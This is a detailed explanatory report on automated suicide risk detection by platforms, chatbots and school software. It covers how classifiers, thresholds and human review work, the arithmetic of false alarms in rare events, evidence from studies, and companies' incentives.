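# Automated suicide risk detection on platforms: how it works, what it does to the people flagged, and how to make it serve them

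## What automated suicide risk detection is and where it is used

Automated suicide risk detection is the use of software to scan what people write, post or search for, looking for signs that they may be thinking of ending their life. Companies that run social networks and chatbots use it on their own users. Other companies sell it to schools and parents. When the software finds a sign, it flags the message, search or account. Then a helpline number appears on the person's screen, a parent or school counsellor gets an alert, or in some cases the police come to the person's door.

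Detection is hard mostly because suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide, they come and go, and people express them in words that others use in jokes, song lyrics and homework.

### Thoughts, self-harm, attempts and deaths

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to an intention with a plan. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without a wish to die. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury when there is no wish to die. A suicide attempt is self-harm with at least some intent to die. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) place these on a spectrum that runs from self-harm that relieves emotional pain, through passive ideation (wishing to be dead) and active ideation, to planning, preparation and attempt. They write that people move along it in both directions,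 sometimes within a single conversation.

The best current American figures come from a yearly government survey of more than 60,000 people. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, published these results for 2025:

| In the past year | Adults, 18 and over | Adolescents, 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 13.9 million (5.3%) | 2.6 million (10.3%) |
| Made a suicide plan | 4.9 million (1.8%) | 1.3 million (5.1%) |
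| Attempted suicide | 2.3 million (0.9%) | 738,000 (2.9%) |
| Non-suicidal self-harm | no figure | 2.8 million (11.2%) |

This is the survey's first figure for self-harm, and it is probably low because another 5.6% of adolescents preferred not to answer and 2.9% were unsure. Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts have become less common among adolescents and young adults since 2021.

Far fewer people die by suicide than consider or attempt it. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, count 48,789 suicides in provisional data for 2025, almost the same as the 48,824 in 2024. Compared with the survey figures, that is one death for roughly every 340 people who reported serious thoughts of suicide and about every 60 who reported an attempt. Worldwide, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, with an estimated 20 attempts for each death, according to the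 World Health Organization's fact sheet *Suicide prevention*. Even software that found everyone with suicidal thoughts, and nobody else, would therefore mostly find people who will not die by suicide.

WHO calls a previous suicide attempt by far the strongest risk factor for suicide, and Saltz and Leibowicz likewise rank past attempts and past self-harm above anything in a person's language or circumstances. Clinicians can ask about this history, and hospitals hold part of the record. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* found 833,335 such visits between 2021 and 2025 in the American data it covered. Platforms normally have none of this information, and most AI systems also lack a safe way to ask for medical history that would satisfy US health privacy law. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear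 only over time. But these summaries can include only what the user typed, so they would miss an attempt three years ago that the user never mentioned.

### Four settings

On a social network, other people can see a user's distress, and the company can use their worried comments and reports alongside the post itself. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says that when another user reports a post on Facebook or Instagram, or machine learning detects it, a trained employee reviews it for imminent risk. That employee can send the poster helpline details or, in serious cases, ask emergency services for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is safe.

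Other users don't see a person's conversation with a chatbot, so they can't notice signs of suicide risk. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject, while companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI act more like a friend. People confide in both. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From that estimate, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) calculates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change significantly as its methods improve.

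Nearly all the large AI developers point users who seem at risk of suicide to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, which takes calls and texts, but their chatbots differ in what else they do. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed the companies' public documents as of February 2026 and found that Gemini redirects users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while ChatGPT keeps talking and may suggest a calming exercise. They knew of no AI developer that passed self-harm cases to the police, although Facebook had by then been doing so for years.

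School software watches pupils' accounts and devices and sends alerts to school staff, who may pass them to parents or the police. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such products. It found that 12 of them monitor pupils both in school and anywhere outside it, and that five cover computers or tablets the pupils own. All 14 use some form of automated analysis, but four do not make clear how they generate alerts. One of the vendors, GoGuardian, announced in September 2025 that its product now also covers pupils' chats with AI.

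Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) shows how much material one vendor handles in a school year. Gaggle's software analysed nearly 6.9 billion items, its staff read 8.7 million of them, and the company passed 482,203 incidents to school districts. About one item in 800 therefore reached a human reader, and about one in 18 of those became an incident passed to a district. These figures cover every kind of concern, including drugs and weapons.

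Parental monitoring apps work much like school software, but for a single family. A parent installs the app on a child's phone or connects it to the child's accounts, and the app sends alerts to the parent. Bark, a well-known seller of these apps, is also one of the 14 school vendors. Platforms have recently begun to build the same function into their own products, so a parent who has linked an account to a teenager's on Instagram or ChatGPT may get an alert without a separate app.

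### From a message to an outcome

The systems differ in detail but follow the same sequence of signal, classifier, threshold, human review, response and outcome. For example, suppose Dana, who is 24, types to a chatbot late one evening, "Everyone would manage better without me. I'm too tired to keep pretending."

Those two sentences are the signal, but a simple keyword list would miss them because they contain neither "suicide" nor "die". A clinician would notice them at once, because a leading theory of why people come to want to die centers on both believing they are a burden on others and feeling cut off from them. The text goes to a classifier, a model that reads content and gives it a score or a category. Say Dana's message scores 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

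The company sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. The software flags Dana if the threshold is 0.70 but not if it is 0.80, in which case nobody at the company ever knows about her evening. The company can also set several thresholds, such as a low one for showing a helpline and a higher one for bringing in staff. In simpler systems the score is a count. Instagram's alerts to parents, for example, depend on a few searches for certain terms within a short period.

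If Dana's message scores above the threshold, it may go to human review, where a trained employee reads the flagged content before anyone else is contacted. The reviewer has to judge from the text alone whether Dana is in danger, worn out after a bad week, or writing dialogue for a play. Companies commonly let the software show a helpline number without this review.

The company's response may stay between it and Dana, as a helpline message does, or it may be an escalation, which brings in someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one form of escalation, for adults who have named a contact in advance. The chatbot tells the user that it may notify the contact, and reviewers then look at the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short notice without any of the conversation.

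Suppose Dana's sister gets that notice and calls. Dana may be relieved, or may be furious and never tell a chatbot the truth again. Perhaps Dana was only tired. The company's records include the score, the reviewer's decision and the time of the notice. The outcome is the only step that isn't recorded automatically, so someone would have to ask how Dana is to find out.

### How to count the mistakes

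These systems can flag someone who is not at risk or miss someone who is. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 50 are at risk, the base rate (the share at risk before any testing) is 5%, close to the share of American adults who have serious suicidal thoughts in a year. The performance figures in this example are invented.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
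| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, 855 of 950, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people not at risk whom it does flag, 95 of 950, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are at risk, 40 of 135, or about 30%.

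The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are mistaken. In this example, a false positive rate of 10% means that seven in ten flags are mistaken, not one in ten, because people not at risk outnumber those at risk nineteen to one. The share of mistaken flags rises as the condition gets rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and concedes that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Lowering the threshold flags more people who are at risk, like Dana, but also more who are not, like the playwright.

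All four measures depend on what "at risk" means. Flagging someone who has suicidal thoughts but will never act on them is correct if the system is meant to detect suicidal thoughts and wrong if it is meant to predict death by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The public can learn very little from a company's accuracy figure unless the company also says what its system is meant to detect.

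A false alarm that reaches a school counsellor is less serious than one that sends the police. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes a child at an American elementary school who searched "how to die". GoGuardian's software flagged the phrase, and the school's counsellor got a call. The child was looking for information and was not in danger. The counsellor still values the tool because other alerts had let the school step in when a child needed help.

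### A short chronology

- Before 2017: search engines answer certain queries with a crisis line number, a practice now more than a decade old. Facebook, which began working with prevention experts in 2006, relies largely on users who report worrying posts.
- November 2017: Facebook extends automated detection beyond the United States, though not to the European Union. Rosen, in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reports over 100 wellness checks in a month that began with the software and not with a user's report.
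- By 2024: school districts across the United States have widely adopted monitoring software.
- August 2025: in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company admits that its safeguards have at times failed in sensitive situations, and lists long conversations among the things to fix.
- September 2025: OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announces that chats with signs of acute distress will go to a more careful model, and promises stronger protections for teenagers. Alerts to parents with linked accounts follow.
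- February 2026: Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) introduces the Instagram search alerts, first in four English-speaking countries and from 13 August worldwide. Meta says it is building similar alerts for teenagers' chats with its AI.
- May 2026: OpenAI starts Trusted Contact for adults.
- October 2026: Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, tests ChatGPT's teen safeguards with 450 prompts and gets two parent alerts. OpenAI disputes the findings, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports.

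### Whom the system serves

Companies present these measures as help for the person in distress, and much of it may be, but they have other reasons too. A death that follows an ignored message can bring a lawsuit and headlines, while a needless alert mainly burdens the flagged person and whoever receives it. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta was in the middle of two trials when Instagram announced its alerts to parents, and that one of the cases sought to hold technology companies responsible for harm to children. The timing doesn't prove motive, but it does mean that an alert can be useful to a company whether or not it helps the teenager.

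The published figures don't show how well these systems work. Gaggle told Education Week (2021) that it had saved 1,408 lives in a year, a total based on school districts' reports and on flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. This proxy measure doesn't show how many of those pupils would otherwise have died, or how they fared after the alert. The research organisation RAND has advised districts to track how pupils fare after alerts, K-12 Dive reports. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* found no public research on the accuracy, scale or effectiveness of Facebook's wellness checks. It also cites the legal scholar Mason Marks, who points out that prediction on social media happens outside the health system, almost without regulation, and often by methods the companies keep as trade secrets.

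Dana might have welcomed a helpline number but dreaded a call to the family. People at the company chose the threshold and what would happen above it. They may have been thinking of what would be best for Dana, or of what the company could later show it had done.

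## How a platform decides that a message signals risk

### What a classifier can find

Before training a classifier, a company has to decide whether it should detect any text about suicide, the writer's own suicidal ideation, or, most ambitiously, an attempt that the writer will make in the coming hours or days. A pupil's essay on *Hamlet* fits only the first target. Dana's two sentences to the chatbot may well fit the second. The third requires predicting whether Dana will attempt suicide this week, which even Dana may not know.

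The choice matters because a classifier learns from labelled examples. A careful reader can label a text as being about suicide. A clinician can label ideation by judging the text, but it is better for researchers to ask the person who wrote it. A company would have to find out which of its users later attempted suicide to label attempts. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention records of later attempts when they describe their systems.

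Companies train their software on text that is about suicide or appears to express suicidal thoughts, then often talk as if it had found people about to attempt suicide. Meta's Safety Center credits wellness checks with saving lives, and Gaggle counts the lives it has saved. Both claims rely on the assumption that the people flagged were about to make an attempt. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) warn against this inference in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* A model may recognise suicidal language, or rate a user as at elevated risk, without being able to predict an attempt or a death.

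### Facebook's early classifier

Facebook (2018) explained its classifier in an engineering post that Meta now marks as possibly out of date. The post is still useful as history because it describes the steps in far more detail than Meta's current pages.

Facebook's engineers began with a list of words and phrases that experts associate with suicide. Matching posts against the list didn't separate people in danger from people who had "so much homework" that they wanted to kill themselves. So the team turned to machine learning, using posts that friends and relatives had already reported and the decision a trained reviewer had made on each one.

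Card (2018) explains in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that it was hard to teach a model about context because Facebook had relatively few posts that expressed suicidal thoughts and a vast number about everything else. Facebook made the classifier more precise by training it on negative examples that had worried a friend but that a reviewer had then judged harmless. Many of these posts were similar to the homework example.

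The first version cut each text into chunks of varying length and compared how often each chunk appeared in suicidal posts and in harmless ones. Chunks much more common in suicidal posts got positive weights, and chunks more common in harmless posts got negative ones. A new post's score was based on the weights of its chunks. One model scored the post and another scored the comments under it. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, then combined both scores with the hour, the day of the week and whether the post was on the person's own timeline or a friend's. The engineers included the hour and day because experts regard early mornings and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts.

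Comments also helped to separate emergencies from less urgent cases. Under the posts that reviewers judged most serious, friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "Call anytime". Facebook trained a separate neural network on comments from posts that reviewers had passed on for possible in-person help. In the best version, the text of posts and comments made up about 80% of the weight, and context such as the number of reactions made up the rest.

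Posts with a high enough score went to a reviewer. Software also ordered the reviewers' queue, and Rosen reported that the cases it marked most urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as others. By September 2018, Card counted more than 1,000 wellness checks that had begun with automated detection.

Because the labels were reviewers' decisions, this classifier could at best predict what a reviewer would decide about a post. Facebook called friends' reports and comments its strongest signal, so the software had less evidence about people whose posts nobody answered. That is a serious weakness in a suicide prevention tool, since isolated people are among the most important to find.

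Meta now discloses much less. Its Safety Center mentions "phrases and comments of concern", software that orders the queue, and review by an employee. It gives no threshold or error rate and doesn't describe the model.

According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company built a separate detector for chats with Meta AI, its chatbot, after working with parents and experts on which conversations warrant an alert. The detector is meant to catch a teenager's clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle". It can't use comments from friends, which Facebook had found to be the most telling signals, because friends don't comment on these chats. Meta also reports that it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year over posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't say how many began with automated detection.

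### Claude.ai and ChatGPT

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, chose a broad target. On Claude.ai, a small AI model scans conversations as they happen and flags both possible suicidal ideation and fiction about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's protocol also includes users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. A novelist and a worried brother could both trigger a flag, and neither flag would be an error, because Anthropic built the classifier to find moments when support resources might be useful. A flag puts a banner with crisis resources on the screen, which is a minor interruption for the novelist, but it would be a poor reason to call the novelist's family.

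According to Anthropic's help page, the banner comes from this separate system, not from Claude. The success rates the company publishes measure Claude's replies, so they don't show how often the classifier flags the right conversation. Anthropic's late-2025 models responded appropriately to single messages with clear risk about 99% of the time. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

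OpenAI combines classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (which recognises copies of known material), according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence. Risk is harder to detect in long conversations, because an ordinary question can mean something different given what the person wrote an hour or a week earlier.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to take earlier parts of a conversation into account. A separate model writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry over from one conversation to another. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

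In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI made the test conversations difficult on purpose and published the improvement without the starting rate, so it isn't clear how many cases ChatGPT still gets wrong. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because ChatGPT could repeat a summary's mistake in a later conversation.

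### Message, conversation or account

Companies also have to choose how much text to score at once. On their own, Dana's two sentences are worrying but could come from a play. The full conversation might include a request for help with the play's second act, or a description of three weeks without sleep. Dana's full account history might show that Dana asked last Tuesday who could take over a lease and a cat.

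Scoring single messages is quick and requires the company to keep very little data, but jokes and fiction easily cause errors. Scoring a whole conversation avoids many of those errors. Only scoring activity across the account can show change over days or weeks, but that requires the company to store and combine information that the person may have thought of as separate. Instagram's count of repeated searches is a simple account-level signal.

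The statistics also depend on whether a platform counts users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, compared with its figure of 0.15% for weekly users. The message figure is lower even though it also counts implicit signs, presumably because people in distress also write many messages about other things. False flags, however, add up over an account. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 200 such messages a week has about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged each week.

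*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses account histories to look for people who have not yet mentioned suicide. There may be many such people, since a meta-analysis cited in the paper estimates that only 46.3% of people with suicidal ideation disclose it. The data came from 500 Reddit users who had posted in r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and 500 who had never taken part in any mental health forum. For the first group, the model received what they wrote before their first r/SuicideWatch post, the replies they got, and posts by the users most closely connected to them.

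The best model classified about 95% of cases correctly. Psychologists on the team read the earlier posts of 150 of the forum users and found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of the histories, so the model was detecting less obvious signals. But it was predicting a first post in a forum, on average a day and a half ahead, rather than a suicide attempt. Half the sample were future posters, a far higher share than on a real platform. Because the comparison group had stayed out of every mental health forum, the model may partly have learned to recognise people who talk about their mental health.

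### Do flags track severity?

A platform that can respond with anything from a helpline number to a call to the police needs to know how serious each case is. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim tested whether existing tools can measure severity in *Beyond the Flag* (2026). They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch by hand during one week in May 2026. Kim, a psychiatrist at McLean Hospital and Harvard Medical School, sorted them into four levels based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument.

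| Level | What the post contains | Posts | What a clinician would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide, with no clear sign that the writer is at risk | 127 | Make sure resources are available |
| Ideation | Hopelessness, feeling like a burden or wishing not to exist, without a plan | 54 | Talk, make a safety plan, follow up |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of preparation or urgency | 123 | Evaluate the person promptly |
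| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or another acute crisis | 212 | Treat it as an emergency |

The researchers then ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation service, which outside developers use to check text for harmful content. It returns scores between 0 and 1 for self-harm, and they set thresholds to sort these scores into the four levels. They judged the results mainly by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

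The service separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.860, but its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. Most of its errors overstated the risk. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts into Attempt. A platform that relied on its ratings to choose a response would treat many people as emergencies when, by the psychiatrist's reading, they needed a conversation or an appointment.

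General language models did better when the researchers gave them the clinical definition of each level. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an average F1 of 0.562 and put 59% of posts at the right level. Larger models did no better, and Haiku did worse on these long posts when asked to reason before answering. Every method scored lowest on Ideation, where F1 ranged from 0.154 to 0.324. Dana's message, which expresses exhaustion and a sense of being a burden, would belong at that level.

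The study's design limits what the gap between the two approaches shows. Kim labelled the posts and wrote both the definitions and the language models' instructions, which gave those models an advantage even though the instructions came before the labels. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts and never differed from Kim, or from each other, by more than one level, but Kim alone labelled the other 496. The researchers set the moderation thresholds by hand, and better ones might have improved the moderation results. All the posts came from a forum about suicide, so the 0.860 doesn't show how well the service would pick out such posts from ordinary traffic.

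In a second test, on 405 short statements written by a clinician, some unrelated to self-harm, the moderation service's F1 for the high-risk levels fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated too many of the milder statements as severe. These tests did not cover the monitoring inside ChatGPT. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, and as Krishnan and colleagues stress, the scores measure agreement with an expert's reading of a text.

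### Labels and validation in the wider research

García-Martínez and colleagues found similar problems in their November 2026 review of 18 studies of social media models that use psychological information, such as signs of hopelessness or loneliness. In some studies, participants answered questions about their own suicidal thoughts. In others, trained coders, psychologists or psychiatrists labelled posts. The rest mostly reused labels from existing datasets.

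The best results came from labelled text. One model, trained and tested on 57,306 texts, about half of them labelled suicidal, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.995. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Models generally performed less well when researchers assessed risk by asking the users themselves. In a study of 841 users that measured risk with the Columbia scale, the model had an AUC of 0.72 and identified 52% of those at high risk. In another study, of 142 Instagram users, the model had an AUC of 0.76 and identified 52% of those with current suicidal ideation. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that recognising text that sounds suicidal is easier than identifying people who are suicidal.

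Validation was weak too. The reviewers rated 13 of the 18 studies at high risk of bias and the other five as unclear. Many had small or unbalanced samples, and some did not properly separate the data used to build a model from the data used to test it. One of the better-tested models, SAIPH, uses Twitter posts. Its developers tried it on two new groups of people who had answered surveys about suicidal thoughts, and the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. This is evidence that posts contain information about ideation. But SAIPH's scores correlated only weakly (0.27) with short-term changes in a person's ideation, and a platform would need to track those changes to know when to step in.

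The studies also underrepresent the people most likely to die by suicide. Where researchers reported gender, most participants were women, but men have much higher suicide rates.

### Human review

Meta says people review every flagged Meta AI chat before a parent gets an alert. In 2017 Facebook had thousands of content reviewers, including, according to Rosen, a dedicated group with specific training in suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a small team of specially trained reviewers who look for signs of acute distress in teenagers' chats. The company says it trains its reviewers in its own policies and protocols, which is not the same as clinical training.

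Reviewers get more context than a classifier that scores single messages. Facebook's reviewers could jump to the moments in a video when viewers' comments, reactions and reports increased. OpenAI says its reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time, though it describes this in connection with violence. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT will give its warning before any conversation goes to a reviewer under this feature. Dana would then know that someone might be reading, and could still phone a sister before the company acted.

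OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour but does not say how often it succeeds. An hour is quick for a careful reading of a long conversation, but it may be far too slow for someone in immediate danger. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a bereavement or intoxication can bring on a crisis very quickly. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

The reviewer's main difficulty is having only text to go on. Even with more time, they couldn't ask Dana about past attempts, a plan or who else is at home, as a clinician could. Experts also disagree about what they read. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable. Judging a person's risk is a different task, but it is at least as hard.

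How many flags reviewers filter out also depends on what the company tells them to do when they are unsure. Meta has chosen to alert parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. Under that rule, a reviewer can stop an obvious mistake, such as a song lyric, but not a doubtful case. Too many flags can also wear reviewers down until they read less carefully, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue.

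Reviewers read only the messages referred to them, so they can correct some false alarms but not misses. On Facebook, a friend could still report a post that the software had missed, but no friend sees a chatbot conversation like Dana's.

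## False alarms and missed cases

### The arithmetic of rare events

Very few people on a platform will attempt suicide in any given week, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag people who won't. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows why. True flags are the base rate times the sensitivity. False flags are the rest of the population times the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. PPV is true flags divided by all flags:

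PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose a hypothetical platform has 100 million users, and 10 in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, will attempt suicide in a given week. This rate is also hypothetical, but its size is realistic, since 0.9% of American adults reported an attempt in the past year, which is roughly 17 per 100,000 a week.

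Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 users at risk, but it also flags 1% of the other 99.99 million users, or about 1,000,000 people. Only 0.9% of its flags are correct. If the engineers raise specificity to 99.9%, false flags drop to about 100,000, but still only 8.3% of flags are correct.

If a human reviewer then checks the flagged cases, recognising 80% of the people who will make an attempt and clearing 95% of those who won't, PPV reaches 59%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's.

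| Illustrative figures | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | 99.9%, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 9,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| False flags | about 1,000,000 | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |
| PPV | 0.9% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Missed, of 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 |

The second check makes the flags far more reliable but almost triples the number of people missed, because the reviewer clears 1,800 people who will later attempt suicide.

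The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, gives the same results more quickly. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk by this ratio. The ratio is 900 for the better classifier and 16 for the reviewer. Starting odds of 1 to 9,999, multiplied by 900 and then by 16, become about 1.44 to 1, or a 59% probability.

### Why a second reader helps less than that

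Multiplying 900 by 16 is valid only if the two checks are independent, and on a platform they aren't, because both work from what the person typed. For example, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a system and trained reviewers who look for signs of serious self-harm before the company notifies a teenager's parent.

The classifier's false flags are the harmless messages that look most like suicidal ones. A reviewer who clears 95% of ordinary harmless messages might clear only 60% of these. In the example, 40,000 false flags would pass review instead of 5,000, and PPV would be 15% instead of 59%. However, the true cases that reach the reviewer tend to be the plainer ones, so the reviewer probably confirms more than 80% of them.

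In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) show that repeated readings of a post can make the same mistakes. They chained three language-model agents: a first screener, a risk specialist and a compliance checker. Each agent could call a post safe or unsafe or pass it on, and a post that all three passed on went to a human. They compared a single reading, majority votes of up to five readings, and a third method that repeated the reading until one answer was clearly ahead, which took nearly 80 calls per post.

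Every version that produced usable answers missed the same five of 50 posts from r/SuicideWatch. If the model had missed one post in ten at random, a majority vote of five readings would have missed only about one in a hundred.

A human reviewer should add more than another run of the software, because a person knows things that a model doesn't, but people also find these posts hard to judge. In *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), two annotators used the Columbia scale's guidelines to label the same 100 posts from a Dutch help forum for adolescents. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fully only after meeting to discuss the posts they had labeled differently.

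Reviewers with a long queue have little time for such discussions. The better classifier in the example produces about 109,000 flags a week. At five minutes per flag, checking them would take about 230 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to go through.

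### Three kinds of false alarm

A system can mistake a figure of speech for a statement about suicide, as when someone jokes that homework is killing them. It can also flag writing about suicide by someone who isn't at risk, such as a novelist's draft or a brother's request for advice. Or it can flag someone who is in distress but not in imminent danger. A flag on Dana's message would be this third kind of false alarm if Dana was worn out and felt like a burden but was never going to make an attempt.

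Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags, with these invented results. In 300 it misread the words, in 250 the writer was not at risk, in 370 the writer was in distress but made no attempt that week, and in 80 the writer did make an attempt. The company could report a false alarm rate of 30%, 55% or 92%, depending on whether it counts the first group, the first two or the first three as mistakes.

| What the company counts as a correct flag | Correct flags | Share of flags that are false alarms |
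|---|---|---|
| The text is about suicide | 700 | 30% |
| The writer is in distress | 450 | 55% |
| The writer attempts suicide that week | 80 | 92% |

All three rates describe the same software on the same day, but each is for a different detection target that a company can choose. A company that wants a flattering figure can report the rate for the easiest target. OpenAI defines precision, another name for PPV, as how often the conversations it flags "really are unsafe". That is a judgement about the conversation, and Dana's flag could count as correct under it.

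Human reviewers are best at correcting cases where the system has misread someone's words. They are less reliable at judging who is at risk, and Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* says that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous". Judging whether the risk is imminent is harder still. Anthropic has a procedure for assessing how specific and how imminent the risk is when concerns reach the company by other routes, such as reports from users.

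### How many ChatGPT users show signs of risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number affected at 1.2 million. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The same share would now be about 1.5 million people.

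That calculation assumes the share hasn't changed, though OpenAI warned that it might. Its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests may improve detection, but they don't measure how many users are at risk.

OpenAI also warns that with conversations this rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the result. Suppose only 0.05% of users showed such signs, and OpenAI's system had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would correctly flag 0.045% of users and wrongly flag another 0.1%, so a raw count of flags would give about 0.15%, or about three times the true figure. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimate for false positives. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out people whose signs were only implicit and those who told ChatGPT nothing.

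The estimate also shows why distress and imminent danger need to be counted separately. A share of 0.15% is 150 users in every 100,000, fifteen times the rate of attempts in the invented example. Even if everyone about to attempt suicide were among those 150, 140 of them would not make an attempt that week.

### What tests measure, and why they flatter

Karnam and Joshi tested their system on 50 posts from r/SuicideWatch and 200 from Reddit communities for depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and emotional support. It missed 10% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and wrongly flagged about 23% of the others.

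Both figures depend on the researchers' labels, which they based on the forum where each post appeared. Of the five missed posts, two explicitly denied any suicidal intent, one asked how to help another person, and two expressed distress only indirectly. A clinician might have agreed with the software on at least the post about helping someone else. Some of the 200 posts labelled safe may well have come from people with suicidal thoughts, since they also write in depression forums. The miss rate is based on only 50 posts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4% to 21%.

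On a second dataset, of 161 labelled chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm, the system missed 28% to 30% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of the safe ones. Some of these labels were wrong too, since annotators had marked several proper refusals as unsafe. Karnam and Joshi report that their adaptive method cut false positives by 40% on this dataset. The percentages are consistent with a fall from seven wrongly flagged replies to four, which could easily be chance.

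Positive cases usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of a platform's posts, and this inflates PPV. In a test set where 28% of posts were suicidal, the best detector that Blum and colleagues trained found 91% of the suicidal posts, and 92% of its flags were correct. These results imply a false positive rate of about 3%. If one message in 2,000 were suicidal, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, about 1.4% of the flags from a detector with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would be correct.

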